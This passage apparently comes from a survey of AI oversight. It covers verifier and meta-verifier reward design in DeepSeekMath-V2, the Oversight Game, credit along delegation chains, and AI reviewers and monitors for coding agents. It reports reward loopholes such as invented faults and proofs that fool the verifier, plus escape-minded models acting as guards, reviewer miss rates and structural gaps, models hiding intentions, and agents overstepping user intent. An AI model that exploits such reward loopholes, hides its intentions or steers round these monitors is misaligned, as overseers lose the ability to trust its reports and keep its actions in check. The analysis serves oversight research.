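Models played only single links, and the rates for whole chains are calculated from those results. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real links may depend on one another. The calculation also depends on the large assumption that a Houdini that loses becomes a trustworthy Guard. A model that tries to escape and fails may still have that goal, and it would then be in charge of the next model. Even a good chain may not stay reliable if people use it repeatedly and one failure is permanent. A chain that works 90% of the time has a less than even chance of getting through seven uses without a failure.

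### Training the overseer along with the agent

An overseer that keeps learning may avoid the frozen reward model's failure. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write mathematical proofs and a verifier to judge them. The verifier lists a proof's faults and scores it 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). At first, the verifier's reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and an expert's.

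This left a loophole. If a proof deserved 0, the verifier could earn the full reward by scoring it 0 and inventing a fault, so it had no reason to find the real one. Experts therefore also scored the verifier's analyses, and a meta-verifier learned to predict those scores. The verifier's new reward was

(score accuracy) × (quality of the analysis according to the meta-verifier),

provided it used the required format. An invented fault now earned little or nothing. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed equally accurate. However, the meta-verifier itself measured this improvement, so some of it could reflect analyses that merely suited the meta-verifier.

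The proof writer also has to assess its own proof. Its reward is

0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score) × (quality of its self-assessment).

If the model writing the proof produces a hopeless one and rates it as perfect, it receives a reward of 0. If it describes the faults accurately, it receives 0.24. A good proof with an accurate self-assessment receives 1, but so does a bad proof that completely fools the verifier and the meta-verifier. The reward encourages accurate self-assessment only for faults that the verifier can detect, so the verifier has to improve as the writer does.

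Shao and colleagues alternated between training the prover and training the verifier. They trained the verifier on new proofs that were hard to judge, which experts labelled at first. Later the verifier examined each proof many times, and meta-verification confirmed or rejected each fault it reported. A proof received a low score if enough faults were confirmed, and a score of 1 if none were. In the last two rounds this procedure replaced the experts entirely, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

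The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Experts confirmed the results, which are good evidence that the whole system works but don't show how much the meta-verifier contributed. One model learned both verification and meta-verification, and each round's proof writer started as a copy of the verifier, so every level of the chain could share the same blind spot.

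*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a verifier that also learns from a meta-verifier's judgement. It examines every proof eight times and accepts only those that pass every examination. If each examination had an independent 40% chance of catching a particular flaw, at least one would catch it 98% of the time. But a flaw that the verifier cannot recognise would pass all eight. On proofs kept out of training, the system reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 82.1 out of 100, well above GPT-5.5.

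### Learning when to ask and when to look

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) trained an agent and an overseer to decide when a check is worthwhile, whereas the proof verifier examines everything. At each step, the agent either acts alone or asks for oversight, and the overseer either trusts the agent or checks it. The overseer can correct an action only if the agent asks and the overseer checks. Both receive the same reward, which falls a little whenever the agent asks or the overseer checks, and falls a lot after an unsafe action.

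They first tested this on a grid where an agent had learned its route before lava appeared on it. The overseer could only pick a random move that avoided the lava. An unsafe move reduced the reward by 50, while asking and looking each reduced it by 0.1. Unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero, and the agent asked and the overseer looked about 28% of the time, compared with about half at the start.

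The main experiment used two separately fine-tuned copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model and 144 simulated office and household tasks. In one task, the agent had to give guests access to a smart lock without knowing exactly which guests the user meant. On tasks kept out of training, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the overseer looked at 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones.

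The players could also have got stuck never asking or looking, since neither would gain by changing alone. They probably avoided this on the grid because each began by asking or looking about half the time, so the other could benefit from responding.

The shared reward makes the problem much easier than auditing an agent with something to hide. The overseer loses as much from an unsafe action as the agent does, so it has no reason to neglect its work, and nobody oversees it. Overman and Bayati designed the game for cooperative agents and note that a model played the human.

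### Credit and blame along a chain of delegates

Oren (2023), in *Revisiting MAB based approaches to recursive delegation*, studied chains of delegation, in which an agent may hand a task to another agent, which may hand it on again. "MAB" stands for multi-armed bandit, the slot-machine problem that Derstroff and colleagues used for choosing advisers.

In Oren's example, agent a can give a task to b or c. Agent b passes it to d or e, and c always passes it to f. Agent d succeeds 20% of the time, e 90% and f 70%. If b happens to choose d, the task will probably fail, and a will blame b and turn to c. Agent a may then settle for f's 70% without ever trying e. It mistakenly rates b as if b did the work itself, when b's value depends on which agent it chooses.

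Oren modified four standard bandit algorithms so that an agent values a delegate by the paths that run through it. The modified form of Thompson sampling draws a plausible success rate for each agent that could finally do the task, based on its record, and passes the highest one back up the chain. This version beat ordinary Thompson sampling in random networks of 10, 20 and 50 agents. Of the other three algorithms, one hardly changed, another got worse because it explored too much, and the third was still behind its ordinary form after 20,000 rounds with 50 agents. In sparse networks with few choices, the modification made almost no difference.

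All of these agents can see the whole network and who did each task. In the harder case, which Oren leaves to future work, a delegate can take credit for a success without saying who achieved it, or blame someone further down for a failure. A purchasing agent that delegated its vetting to a subcontractor could do both. The firm would then have to judge the agent's choice of subcontractor and its account of what happened, as well as the report.

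### Reviewers in everyday use

Chains with one AI reviewer are already widely used for coding agents, which write and run software for their users. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that reviews the agent's riskier actions before they run. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving.

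The review has two stages. A quick filter flags anything doubtful, and a slower stage reconsiders only the flagged actions. On its own, the filter blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. Adding the slower stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Because the slower stage can only overturn blocks, it can't catch what the filter missed, and it sometimes releases a dangerous action. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, university researchers found a much higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous requests.

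The agent can also delegate work to other agents, which creates a problem like Oren's. A subagent treats the main agent's instruction as if it came from the user, so everything it does looks authorised. The reviewer therefore checks the task when the main agent hands it over and the subagent's whole record of actions when the work comes back. The decision goes to the user after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session.

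The person at the end of a chain of overseers may be its least reliable member. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request during a coding session. They refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same requests. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than real users would. But real users also approve 97% of such requests, while rejecting 39% of the agent's plans. This suggests that a person is more useful for making a few important decisions than hundreds of small ones.

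Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with human approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer. Another model graded the harm, and Anthropic gives no figure for that model's accuracy. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

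OpenAI's Codex has a similar reviewer, which examines only actions that would leave a restricted area of the computer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its use with 10,000 actions inside the company. The reviewer examined 720 of them and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and asked the user after the other three. In tests with artificial cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of actions that went too far. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions.

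Another OpenAI reviewer looks for bugs in finished code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that in October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company. Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The company gets regular evidence about false alarms because a person reads each comment and decides whether to act on it. It gets much less evidence about misses because a bug that the reviewer overlooks produces no comment.

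The code reviewer and writer are the same underlying model, so their blind spots may overlap. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model is learning to get around its own checks, but say there is no clean, direct way to measure this. Developers acted on 46% of the reviewer's comments on code written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% for human code. Trębacz and colleagues take the small difference as a sign that the reviewer still works on its own model's code.

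OpenAI also runs a monitor over its internal coding agents. IT Brief UK reports that in five months the monitor covered tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. It also flagged every incident that employees reported separately. The employees' reports are a partial check on the monitor because they came from another source, but they cover only behaviour that employees noticed.

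No published field data seem to show how many of an AI reviewer's mistakes a second agent catches when it checks the reviewer's decisions. A company could collect such data by adapting Rahman's planted violations. It would plant known bad approvals in the reviewer's record and count how many the second agent found.
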